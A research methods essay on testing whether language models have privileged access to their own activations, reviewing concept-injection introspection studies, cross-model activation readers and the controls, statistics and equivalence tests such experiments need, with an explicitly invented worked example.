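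- If one model is better, most disagreements will have it right and the other wrong. Suppose A answers 70% correctly, B answers 60%, and they differ on 20%. A is then right on three quarters of the disagreements, so a reader can score 75% there by always predicting that A succeeds. Equal numbers of each kind of disagreement prevent this.
- Choosing items on which the *readers* disagree would select on the result of the experiment. The choice should depend only on the sources.

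Training a probe or reader only on disagreements creates another problem, because B is always wrong in that set when A is right. A probe on B's activations could therefore predict whether A is right by detecting whether B is right and reversing the result. Ashuach and colleagues avoided this by training on all questions and testing only on disagreements.

Their solution may still exaggerate A's lead. Because the models usually agree, a probe on B's activations learns to predict A's success from signs of B's success. When the models disagree, those signs predict the wrong outcome. Some of A's lead may therefore come from the outside probe's errors rather than from extra information in A's activations. The comparison with the embedding model reduces this concern. That model doesn't answer questions, so it has no success of its own for a probe to detect, and the own-model probes beat it too.

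Ashuach and colleagues also considered whether disagreements are harder in a way that favours a model's own probe. They argue that extra difficulty should hurt all probes equally, whereas the other models' probes got much worse. But those probes would also get worse if they had learned the wrong signal from agreements, so the argument doesn't fully answer the objection.

### Four controls, in order

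The cheapest controls should come first, because they may show that the task needs replacing before anyone fine-tunes new models.

1. **Text-only reader.** Give each reader the source's text and the question, but no activation. Train the text-only readers to answer in the same style as the activation readers, so that long answers don't lower their scores. If they do as well as the activation readers, the task can't show that anyone has read more than the text.

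2. **Empty or shuffled activation.** Keep the trained reader and its question, but remove the activation or replace it with one from another item. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends a test without activations as a standard check. A shuffled activation from the same source is a useful addition, because it is a familiar kind of input and may still reveal which source it came from. The experimenter can calculate the own-pair excess from these runs too. If it is 6 points with shuffled activations and 8.5 with the correct ones, most of the apparent advantage doesn't depend on what the activation contains about the item.

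3. **Conflicting knowledge.** Fine-tune A and B on different facts about the same invented people, with the details assigned at random. Before running the readers, use a classifier to check that the activations contain these facts. Then count how often each reader gives the source's fact, its own fact, or the answer that the person's name suggests. Reader A should give B's facts when it reads B.

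4. **Disagreement subset.** Repeat the comparison on ordinary questions that the two sources answer differently, and report the result alongside the score on all questions. Close siblings may have few such questions. If they disagree on only 30 out of 1,000, a 10-point advantage on that subset amounts to three answers.

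## Testing whether a remaining advantage is self-access

If an own-pair excess survives all these controls, it could come from self-access or from compatibility that the similarity measures missed. Adding more readers and items won't show which, because a model's own activations are always in its own coordinates. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to create compatible activations that aren't the model's own, or make the model's own activations incompatible.

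### A copy's activation and a rotated activation

In the copy condition, the reader receives an activation from an exact copy of the model or from another run of the same model, so the activation is compatible with the reader but isn't its own. In the rotation condition, the reader receives its own activation after the experimenter multiplies it by a fixed random rotation. The activation still encodes the word, but no longer along directions that the reader's weights use.

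| Activation | If compatibility explains the advantage | If self-access explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Own, unchanged | High score | High score |
| From an exact copy or another run | Equally high score | Lower score, or the model notices that the state isn't its own |
| Own, rotated | Score falls to guessing and recovers when the rotation is undone | Some advantage over siblings remains |

We already know the result of the copy condition for most activation readers, because every "own" activation in the reader studies above came from another run, usually of another copy. Self-access could explain these readers' success only in a weaker sense, in which training gave the model a mechanism for monitoring states like its own, and it works just as well on a copy's.

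The copy condition is a real test of self-access when the model still holds the computation it has to report on. The experimenter could ask A to choose a word from a list without writing it, use a probe to check that A's activations contain the choice, and then ask which word A chose. In some trials, the experimenter would replace A's activations, before asking, with those of a copy that had chosen a different word. If A's report depends only on the vectors present, A will name the copy's word without detecting the swap. If A has information about which states it produced, it should sometimes detect the swap. Other trials should swap in activations from a copy that chose the same word, to check whether A is detecting only the interference.

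A low score in the rotation condition is weak evidence on its own, because a genuine self-monitor would also have to read activations in some coordinates, and rotating them could make it fail too. A better test is to rotate both siblings' activations, place a trainable linear map in front of each reader, and retrain every reader with the same amount of data, so that the coordinates are equally new to all of them at the start.

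Suppose the own-pair excess was 8.5 points before the rotation, and afterwards the own pairs score 62 and 55 and the other pairs score 58 and 57. The excess has fallen to 1 point, so compatible coordinates probably accounted for most of the original advantage. If the excess had stayed near 8.5 points, the cause could be self-access or knowledge that each reader shares with its source. A linear map can exactly undo the rotation of A's own activations but can only approximately translate B's, so the experimenter still needs to match reconstruction accuracy across the pairs.

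### Two linked copies of one model

Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, ran an experiment close to the copy condition. As a model processes text, its attention blocks store a key vector and a value vector for each token in the key-value cache, which they read when processing later tokens. Xu gave two copies of one model different instructions, then let one copy, the receiver, read the other's cache along with its own. The copies had identical weights, so their coordinates matched exactly.

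Each copy read a private card about choosing a delivery service. One card might give fastest delivery as the priority and the other highest reliability. Both cards named their holder and gave the priority of a bystander, Robin. Only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge for packages sent on a Thursday, so the receiver could learn the amount only through the link.

Xu arranged the caches in two ways. In the overlapping layout, the partner's cache had the same token positions as the receiver's own. In the other layout, the partner's cache came just before the receiver's first token. Moving the cache only required rotating its keys the way the model itself does to encode position, so it did not change the coordinates. The table shows percentages of answers over 600 episodes per model.

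| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the partner's surcharge, either layout | 100 | 100 |
| Claims the partner's priority as its own, no link | 0 | 0 |
| Claims it as its own, overlapping | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| Claims it as its own, partner's cache in front | 5.0 | 43.4 |
| Names the partner's priority correctly, overlapping | 17.3 | 41.0 |
| Names it correctly, partner's cache in front | 12.8 | 31.5 |

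With overlapping caches, the receiver reported its partner's priority as its own about as often as a model that ignored ownership would. The name on the card didn't prevent this. When Xu rewrote the partner's card in the third person, Qwen still reported the priority as its own 47.8% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary card in the same episodes.

With the partner's cache in front, Qwen almost stopped giving the wrong priority as its own. But it also named its partner's priority correctly less often, and gave Robin's instead more often. The new position made the partner's priority less prominent in all of Qwen's answers, without making Qwen better at matching each priority to its owner.

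The most useful control for studies of self-access replaced the partner's cache with a copy of the receiver's own. Xu asked the receiver whether another participant's memory had been inserted. With the linked cache counting double, Qwen answered yes 1.1% of the time with no link, 96.1% with its partner's cache and 93.9% with a copy of its own. Without the control, Qwen would have seemed to recognise foreign memories almost perfectly. Across both models and both layouts, the receiver's answers distinguished a partner's cache from a copy of its own with a score of only 0.52 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

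This is good evidence that matching coordinates can let a model fully use another model's content without any information about whose content it is. But Xu studied caches that contained whole documents, in two small models that were not trained for the task. A model might still have information about the activations that produced a single answer, and a trained reader might learn to use features that these models did not use.

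### Four criteria and the injected-thought experiment

The receiver in Xu's experiment had to say whose a state was. A simpler question is whether a model can report on its state as a state, rather than just saying whatever that state makes it likely to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four criteria for such a report:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state is correct.
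- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so it would change if the state did.
- **Internality.** The influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. A model that reads its own odd replies and concludes that it has been tampered with would fail.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers a fact about its state before or while reporting it, instead of just translating the state into words.

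When reader A names "bread" from an activation, the answer can meet the first three criteria without meeting the fourth. If a vector makes the word "bread" more likely, a model that has begun to write "the word is" can finish the sentence without recognising anything about its own processing. The same is true of reader B and of any sibling with suitable coordinates.

The experiment is meant to prevent such direct translation by asking a question whose answer isn't the injected concept. The researchers told several Claude models that someone might inject a "thought" into their processing. They added a concept vector to the residual stream in some trials and asked whether the model detected anything. If a vector for "bread" only made the model more likely to say "bread", that wouldn't be enough for it to answer yes. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified the concept about 20% of the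 time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one.

In one example, the vector represented text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its answer, before it had written anything from which it could infer the injection. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't directly demonstrate metacognitive representation and that other details in the models' descriptions may be invented.

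Another of its experiments resembles the copy condition. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. If they also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its judgement therefore depended on its internal states, which supports grounding. However, the model also treated the injected state as its own.

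### Misleading prompts

In these experiments, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unaltered but used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with [concept]".

When Gemma-3-27B could report only an injected thought or no injection, it reported an injection in none of the normal trials, 10.9% of the injected trials and 48.5% of the gaslight trials, which manipulated the prompt instead of the activations. However, neither option described a manipulated prompt, so Gemma had no accurate way to report that something was wrong in the gaslight trials.

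Adding a third option fixes this. The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B classified each kind of trial, in percentages, with one version of the instructions.

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injection | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Gaslight prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the model can't reliably tell the two interventions apart. On the injected trials, its answers were split almost evenly between them. But it reported an injection more than twice as often after a real injection as after a gaslight prompt. This is weak evidence that it can distinguish them, because results varied widely between concepts and the researchers used the layer and strength at which each model did best. With another version of the instructions, the same model was near chance.

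Even perfect scores wouldn't have shown the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues require for introspection. They also note that a model might monitor its states without being able to tell where a disturbance came from. So failure on this test doesn't show that a model lacks introspection, but it removes one reason to infer introspection from success on the original task.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

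Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. They counted only coherent answers. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection 53.9% of the time and named the right concept 13.9% of the time. Llama's figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the 30 to 50 trials without one.

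The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen named "apple" in 74.8% of its wrong guesses, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning the models detect that something has changed but not what changed.

Further tests also separated detection from identification:

- When the researchers put the injected word in the model's earlier reply, correct identification rose by up to 17.7 points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. Identification rose more than detection at every layer.
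- When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often at later layers.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer.

The model may therefore often write correct names because continued injection makes them more likely, rather than because it has identified its earlier state.

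In the most revealing control, Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into a model and asked it whether *another* model, shown in a transcript, had received an injection. The transcript held no evidence either way. At many layers, the injected model answered yes about as often as when asked about itself, which suggests that the injection and the question's wording together simply made it more likely to say yes.

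At some early layers, the model answered yes much more often about itself than about another model. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of direct access. They then noticed that the question about another model was much longer, which could itself produce such a gap. When they put the first-person question in the same long format, its yes rate fell to around the third-person rate. When they shortened the third-person question instead, its yes rate rose a great deal, though it often remained below the first-person rate. They now say they have lost confidence in their original interpretation.

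Other questions also produced false reports. At the settings where detection worked well, Qwen said it could feel its hands in up to 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it said Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts much more often than this at the same settings, so a general tendency to agree can't explain all of the detection. But the false reports make the size of the real effect uncertain.

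This evidence has limited bearing on a hidden-word experiment. A content-agnostic detector can't explain why reader A names "bread" more accurately than reader B, because it detects only that something has changed. The activation readers, by contrast, can report content without being asked whether the state is unusual. Finding a detector in model A therefore wouldn't show that it produced A's advantage as a reader.

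### Locating an injection in fixed text

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could report where an injection occurred. The prompt contained ten labeled words. The researchers either added a concept vector to the activation at one of the words or made no change, and the model had to answer with that word's label, or "none" if there was no injection. The text was identical in all cases, and the researchers scored the answer from the model's first output token, so the model couldn't use its own earlier words as evidence. A general tendency to say yes also couldn't reveal the right position.

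The table gives average accuracy over six ways of labeling the words. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Correct position after an injection (%) | "None" when nothing changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0 | 87.8 |

These results meet the first three criteria better than the free-form reports do. They are somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary tests. The results also depended on format. When its digit labels were shuffled, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13.3% of trials without an injection.

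The models could not locate the change when the injected vector was a random one of the same length, so they weren't merely responding to the size of the change. Their answers were also inaccurate when the concept word appeared at one of the positions and nothing was injected. The models' ability to report the injection therefore depended on some feature of adding a concept vector where the text gave no reason for it.

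The researchers then examined the models' activations at the end of the prompt. In the middle layers, they already differed between trials where the model would report a position and trials where it would answer "none". A few layers later, a simple clustering method could suddenly identify which position had received the injection.

To find the parts of the model responsible, they replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with outputs from other runs. Each attention head is a part of an attention block that draws information from earlier tokens in its own way. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select which position it reported.

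In one test, the gate heads received outputs from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads received outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position about 38% to 40% of the time and the gate heads' position 3% to 5% of the time. When the gate heads instead received outputs from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even though the router heads still supplied the position. A model can therefore fail to report information about its state that a simple method can recover.

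Zou and colleagues reject the claim that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. They argue that, by the four criteria, detecting an internal change is introspective if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change. The separate roles of the gate and router heads support this, because the model must convert a vector for "bread" into an answer such as "6". But the heads could do this by responding to unusual patterns without representing those patterns as features of the model's own processing.

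Their analysis also shows that, within a single model, changes are easier to detect when they lie along directions that the gate heads already use. For concepts that the model located more easily, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for the harder ones, but the heads' queries responded to it 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. If siblings differ in these directions, a model might also detect its own concept vectors better than a sibling's, so even a self-monitoring mechanism could produce an advantage that comes from compatible coordinates.

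### Training reports to follow the state

Training with interventions can discourage readers from ignoring the state. The experimenter changes a state without changing the text and rewards the reader only if its report changes to match. For example, if the experimenter inserts an activation for salt on half the prompts about bread, a reader that relies only on the text will be wrong half the time.

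Singh and colleagues describe two studies in which researchers created or changed the states that models had to report. In one, Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect injected vectors. It detected 95.5% of injections with no false positives, and models without this training did much worse.

In the other, Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences instead of new activations. They fine-tuned the models to choose between options, such as flats or holidays, for 100 imaginary people. Each person's choices followed five randomly chosen weights, which never appeared in the training text. The models' reports of these weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. After the models were trained on accurate reports about some people, the correlations for others rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

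Because the weights were random, the models couldn't guess them from what people usually like. Unmodified models given the same questions had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have stored a fact about each preference during fine-tuning and later recalled it without monitoring any decision.

Intervention training makes it harder to succeed without using the state, but it doesn't establish self-access. As Singh and colleagues point out, fine-tuning may create a mechanism for the task instead of revealing one the model already had. A sibling trained on the same altered activations might learn it equally well. The experimenter must therefore train both readers on the same interventions and test them on kinds of change that neither has seen.

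*Introspective Coupling* reports that models trained to explain a similar model often describe themselves more faithfully than they describe that model, which complicates this kind of training. If reader A's explanations of sibling B fit A better than B, A is probably relying on its own computation rather than the information it receives about B. This could produce an own-pair excess even when every reader has the right training data. The better fit would show that A's explanations are connected to A's processing, but A could produce such explanations by working out what it would do itself, without monitoring its states.

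### Does compatibility already count as privileged access?

If the rotation test showed that an advantage came entirely from shared coordinates, some researchers could still call it privileged access. Their strongest argument relies on the definition that requires a model to beat any third party using no more computation. An outsider with different coordinates must spend computation on a translation map, and the model doesn't have to. On this view, having the right coordinates is what makes the access privileged, so it doesn't count as an alternative explanation.

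People who think this way can also point out that every form of access has some physical basis. A person may feel their own hunger because nerves connect their stomach to their brain, and nobody dismisses the feeling for that reason. If a model can use its weights to get reliable information about its activations with little computation, it seems arbitrary to deny that it has access just because we understand how it does so.

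One reply concerns how to count the computation an outsider needs. Applying a map between activations of 4,096 numbers takes about 17 million multiplications, roughly 0.2% of the work an 8-billion-parameter model does for one token. Once the map exists, the outsider needs almost no extra computation per report. Fitting the map takes more, but if we count that, we should also count the million or so examples used to train a model to read itself. The definition is unclear about which of these to count, and the answer could depend on that choice.

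The copy condition raises a bigger problem, because an exact copy of A needs no map and will do as well as A with the same amount of computation. If the copy counts as a third party, A has no privileged access to any activation that it reads in a fresh run. If a defender replies that the copy is the same model as A, then the privilege belongs to everyone who has the weights, which for an open model includes anyone who downloads them.

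Whether access is privileged therefore depends on which observers we compare the model with. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about Plunkett's experiment, in which the models had privileged access compared with an observer limited to one conversation, but not compared with one who could sample many of their choices and estimate the weights.

Singh and colleagues object more fundamentally that access to activations isn't enough for introspection without a second-order representation, even if the access takes little compute or is exclusive to the model. They compare an ordinary program, which uses values in memory, with a *reflective* program, which can also get descriptions of those values and act on them. A reader with compatible coordinates may just be using the values, without any description of them.

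They suggest three kinds of evidence for such a second-order representation. The representation should generalise as its content implies, so a representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for example to express less confidence. And it should be distinguishable from the cue that triggers it. If a proposed monitor responds to long vectors, the experimenter should test it on long vectors that occur without an intervention and on interventions that leave vector length unchanged.

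To show self-access, reader A would need to do more than report "bread" accurately. It should be able to use the fact that it was processing bread, for instance to distinguish a word it was considering from one it had only read. The circuit involved should also do something that A's ordinary use of the bread direction doesn't explain.

Critics can reply that this standard is too demanding to be useful. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. If nobody can test for it, requiring it could exclude any model, whatever the model does. And on some views, self-knowledge doesn't require this kind of internal monitor. People may infer their own states much as they infer other people's, or answer "do I believe it will rain?" by considering whether it will rain.

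Lederman and Mahowald argue that content-agnostic detection fits an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, which they describe as genuine detection of an anomaly followed by an invented explanation. If human introspection sometimes works this way, we shouldn't require a model's introspection to give a complete and accurate view of its own states.

The argument from resource use is persuasive for practical purposes. An auditor who needs an accurate description of a model's activations may reasonably prefer the model's own reader to a sibling model that needs translation, whatever causes the difference. The argument is much less persuasive as evidence of self-knowledge, because the same weights would read a copy's activation equally well and could fail on the model's own activation after a rotation. A claim of privileged access should therefore specify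 the outside observer, including whether it had a copy of the weights, a fitted map or neither, and whether the resources counted include those used for training.

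## A worked analysis from raw scores to a verdict

No published study seems to match own and sibling activations on decodability, reconstruction, damage and format at the same time, though a few come close. Zhang and Xin tested translated activations against several controls but did not require a reader to describe anything. Ferrara combined matched damage with probes and a text-only observer but did not compare siblings. Baldelli and colleagues estimated an own-pair excess with confidence intervals but did not insert activations. The worked example is therefore invented, including every number about models A and B.

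Suppose a laboratory trains two copies of one base model, A and B, for a long time on different text. It then writes 400 questions of taste, such as which of four things to take on a long walk. Each model reads each question, and the researcher records one activation just before the answer. A reader gets this activation and the four options, but not the question, and has to report two things:

- **Choice:** which option the source will pick. Guessing is right 25% of the time.
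- **Doubt:** whether the source's first choice is well ahead of its second or almost tied with it. About half the items are of each kind, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

The correct answers come from the source's own output probabilities. The laboratory trains a separate reader for each of the four pairs and repeats each run five times with different random seeds.

Before looking at any scores, the researcher writes down that only the result after all the controls will count, and that an advantage under 3 points is too small to matter. The laboratory wouldn't maintain a separate reader for every model for such a small gain.

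### The scores after each control

In these tables, AB is again reader A's score on B's activations, and the last column is the own-pair excess. Each row keeps the controls from the rows above it.

| Choice | Items | AA | BB | AB | BA | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 400 | 64 | 60 | 51 | 53 | 10.0 |
| Translation | 400 | 61 | 57 | 55 | 54 | 4.5 |
| Probe matching | 340 | 62 | 59 | 57 | 57 | 3.5 |
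| Damage calibration | 340 | 61 | 59 | 58 | 58 | 2.0 |
| Common format | 340 | 61 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 1.5 |
| Text-answerable items removed | 240 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 0.5 |

| Doubt | Items | AA | BB | AB | BA | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 400 | 75 | 72 | 62 | 61 | 12.0 |
| Translation | 400 | 73 | 71 | 64 | 62 | 9.0 |
| Probe matching | 340 | 73 | 70 | 64 | 63 | 8.0 |
| Damage calibration | 340 | 72 | 70 | 64 | 63 | 7.5 |
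| Common format | 340 | 72 | 69 | 64 | 63 | 7.0 |
| Text-answerable items removed | 240 | 71 | 68 | 63 | 63 | 6.5 |

Translation has the largest effect on the choice question. The researcher translates each sibling's activations into the reader's coordinates and adds the same kind of noise to the reader's own. The excess falls by 5.5 points, but only 2.5 points come from better scores on the siblings' activations. The other 3 come from worse scores on the reader's own, a split that the excess alone doesn't show.

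For probe matching, the researcher keeps the 340 items whose answers probes recover with similar confidence from both sources. This makes the information equally available to a probe, but not necessarily to a reader. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two can differ greatly. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues altered the activations of one sentence out of nine in OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public training checkpoints, and asked the model which sentence it was. From the checkpoint at 8.4 billion training tokens to the released base model, a probe's accuracy at finding the sentence barely changed, from 98.3% to 99.1%, while the model's own accuracy rose from chance (11.1%) to 89.6%.

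The next steps are to calibrate damage and use a common format, because details of delivery, such as the layer or the order of options, can produce a result by themselves. Rubin and colleagues found that the released model located 89.6% of changes at layer 0 but only 37.7% of changes of the same relative strength at layer 6. In one condition, Babu and colleagues gave models a list of another model's past choices and always put the chosen option first. The list seemed to make the models imitate that model less well, but much of the loss disappeared when the researchers randomised the order and used more stable questions.

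Last, the researcher drops the 100 items that readers can answer reliably from the full question alone. The excess for choice falls to half a point, while the excess for doubt is still 6.5 points.

### Resampling items, training runs and maps

Another 240 items, or another five training runs, would have given slightly different results. To find out how different, the researcher can resample the data:

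1. Draw 240 items at random from the 240, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for all four pairs.
2. For each pair, draw five of its training runs in the same way.
3. Recalculate the excess.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

A hard item is usually hard for all the readers, so using the same items for every pair cancels out much of that difficulty in the excess. Baldelli and colleagues likewise used the same resampled sessions for all the models that wrote sentences for a given subject. They also refitted their estimates of skill and difficulty on every resample, so the interval included the uncertainty in those estimates. If several items are rewordings of one question, the researcher should draw them as a group.

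The translation map is another source of error. If the researcher fits one map and uses it throughout, the map's errors affect every run, and resampling the runs can't detect them. It is better to fit a separate map for each training run, using a fresh sample of documents, so that the differences between runs include the uncertainty in the map. Refitting made almost no difference for the digit networks that Truong and Phan studied, but a map between language models may vary more.

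Error bars can also miss uncertainty from the choice of settings. For some of their comparisons, Rubin and colleagues used the same three random seeds to choose the settings and to estimate the error. They warn that the error bars for these comparisons don't represent three independent experiments.

Suppose the excess for a single item, averaged over runs, has a standard deviation of 40 points on both questions. Suppose also that the overall scores of different runs for the same pair have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The standard error (SE) of the excess is then given by

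$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{40^2}{240} + \frac{2.5^2}{5} = 6.67 + 1.25 = 7.92,$$

so it is about 2.8 points. The 95% interval is −5.0 to 6.0 for choice and 1.0 to 12.0 for doubt. (With only five runs, resampling tends to underestimate the variance between runs by about a fifth, so the formula is safer here.)

### How many items a 3-point effect needs

The experiment was too small to answer the question. The doubt result is significantly above zero, but its interval is too wide to determine whether the advantage exceeds 3 points. The choice result is compatible with both no advantage and a 6-point advantage.

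For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). If items were the only source of error, a 3-point effect would need

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 40}{3}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}400 \text{ items.}$$

Variation between training runs also adds a standard error of 1.12 points with five runs per pair, however many items there are. An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors in size to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is at least 3.1 points here. No number of items would therefore give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. With 20 runs per pair, about 1,900 items would be enough.

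Small samples can also produce effects that disappear with more data. In Ferrara's test of eight models, Mistral-7B-Instruct seemed able to detect changes to its processing, with a $d'$ of 0.54 from 68 pairs of runs. Adding six pairs reduced this to 0.37, and a test with 3,646 pairs gave 0.02.

### Why "not significant" isn't "no advantage"

To show no advantage worth caring about, the researcher needs an equivalence test. This checks whether the data rule out every excess at least as large as the margin, in either direction, whereas an ordinary test checks whether they rule out an excess of zero. Here the equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against an excess of 3 or more and one against an excess of −3 or less. Both succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and 3.

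For choice, the 90% interval is −4.1 to 5.1, so the test fails. This supports only the conclusion that the experiment found no evidence of an advantage, which is weaker than saying that no advantage exists. Karvonen and colleagues describe their result the same way when models predicted themselves no better than another model did.

The margin must be fixed in advance, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin just outside it. Ferrara avoids choosing one by reporting the smallest margin the data would support. This would be 5.1 points for the invented choice result, and it was about a tenth of a percentage point in Ferrara's largest test. The opposite error is to treat a statistically significant effect as a useful one. In the same test, the interval for $d'$, from 0.0017 to 0.0062, excluded zero, so the models' reports were significantly better than chance, but they were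 of no practical use.

Sometimes only an upper limit on the gain matters. Babu and colleagues report with 95% confidence that any average gain in fidelity from a model's self-description was below 0.01 in every condition that put the description in the system prompt. An unrelated model and a fresh copy differ by about 0.09 on this scale, so the limit rules out all but a small average benefit. The limit is more convincing because a list of answers from the model that wrote the description did raise fidelity, which shows that the test could detect a gain.

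An equivalence test usually needs more data than an ordinary one. If the true excess is zero, the laboratory needs about 2,200 items, with 20 runs per pair, for an 80% chance of showing that the excess is within 3 points of zero. Since 40% of items failed the filters, it has to write about 3,700 to get that many. Suppose it does so and repeats the whole analysis.

| | Excess | 90% interval | 95% interval |
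|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.4 | −1.3 to 2.1 | −1.6 to 2.4 |
| Doubt | 5.8 | 4.1 to 7.5 | 3.8 to 7.8 |

The choice advantage is now too small to matter, because its 90% interval lies inside the margin. The doubt advantage remains and is larger than 3 points.

### The order of the controls

The first table's split of the choice advantage, 5.5 points for coordinates and 1.5 for damage, depends on the order of the controls. Activations in foreign coordinates often disturb a reader more, so translating them also reduces the damage. Any effect the two controls share is counted under whichever is applied first.

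Suppose the researcher tries the two controls separately, without the others:

| Choice excess | Damage not calibrated | Damage calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Not translated | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Translated | 4.5 | 3.0 |

If translation comes first, it removes 5.5 points and damage calibration removes 1.5. If damage calibration comes first, it removes 4 points and translation removes 3. The total is 7 either way. Averaging the two orders gives 4.25 points to translation and 2.75 to damage calibration. This is a reasonable summary, though the full table is more informative.

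Even the final excess can depend on the order of the controls if one control affects which items another removes. The researcher should therefore choose the items on separate runs and use the same list for every order.

This problem is worse for percentages of a small total. Ferrara planned to estimate what share of the models' detection came from the disturbance pushing the answer directly towards certain words, without the model registering any change. But the models reported a change only 0.14 percentage points more often in altered runs than in sham runs. Dividing by a number so close to zero would have given mostly noise, so Ferrara reported no share.

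### When matching removes a real effect

A control can also remove the effect that the experiment is looking for. Suppose each sibling really does monitor its own doubt, and records it along a direction that only its own weights use in this way. This would be a genuine form of self-access, but several of the controls would weaken it:

- Noise from translation errors could blur the record in a reader's own activations.
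- Probe matching would drop items where one source's record was especially clear.
- Damage calibration would shrink activations with a strong record, because the reader's predictions respond to it.

The loss from damage calibration could be substantial. Suppose a model's own activations cause damage of 0.16 with the record and 0.08 without it. Damage grows roughly with the square of the scale, so reducing 0.16 to 0.08 requires shrinking the activations to about 71% of their length. The record shrinks with them, so the excess may fall even though the original comparison was sound.

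The researcher can partly check for this by asking the reader questions that don't need the activation. If the reader's own activations change its predictions more but it still answers these questions correctly, the larger change may not be damage. In that case, the uncalibrated result deserves more weight.

Ferrara gives a related reason not to select trials by how much the output changed. The intervention causes that change, so selecting on it can distort the comparison. It's better to vary the intervention's strength, which the experimenter controls, and estimate how the score changes with it.

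The researcher can safely equalise the prompt, the answer options and the number of vectors, because self-access couldn't have caused differences in them. Controlling for decodability and damage is riskier, because self-access could have caused differences in those, so the researcher should report the excess with and without these two controls. If the excess remains with them, it is probably a cautious estimate. If it disappears only when they are added, the result is ambiguous.

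### What each result permits

The advantage that remains for doubt doesn't prove self-access, because the fitted map may have missed the directions that represent doubt. The copy and rotation conditions would be the next test.

Success on a narrow task also shows little about other abilities. Rubin and colleagues could partly locate an altered sentence with a probe even in an untrained network (37.2%, against 11.3% with shuffled labels). They therefore argue that a model could succeed at this task without any general ability to inspect its own computation. Truong and Phan similarly distinguish between detecting a network's individual traits, moving those traits into another network, and showing that they still affect behaviour there. Their experiment supports only the claim that the traits can be detected.

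| Result | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| An excess before any controls | These readers work better on their own source |
| After the controls, an interval that includes zero but extends beyond the margin | No evidence of an advantage, though one as large as the upper limit remains possible |
| After the controls, a 90% interval inside the margin | No advantage large enough to matter under these conditions |
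| An excess that disappears only when decodability or damage is matched | Undecided between an unfair comparison and a mechanism that the matching removed |
| After the controls, an interval entirely above the margin | An advantage that the measured differences don't explain, but which may still come from compatibility |
| The same, and the excess remains after rotation and retraining | Coordinates are an unlikely explanation, but self-access and knowledge shared with the source are both possible |
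| The same with shared knowledge ruled out, and the model can also tell its own current state from an exact copy's | Good evidence of self-access for this property |
| The model also beats every outside observer tested at equal or lower cost | Privileged access, as Song and colleagues define it, relative to those observers |
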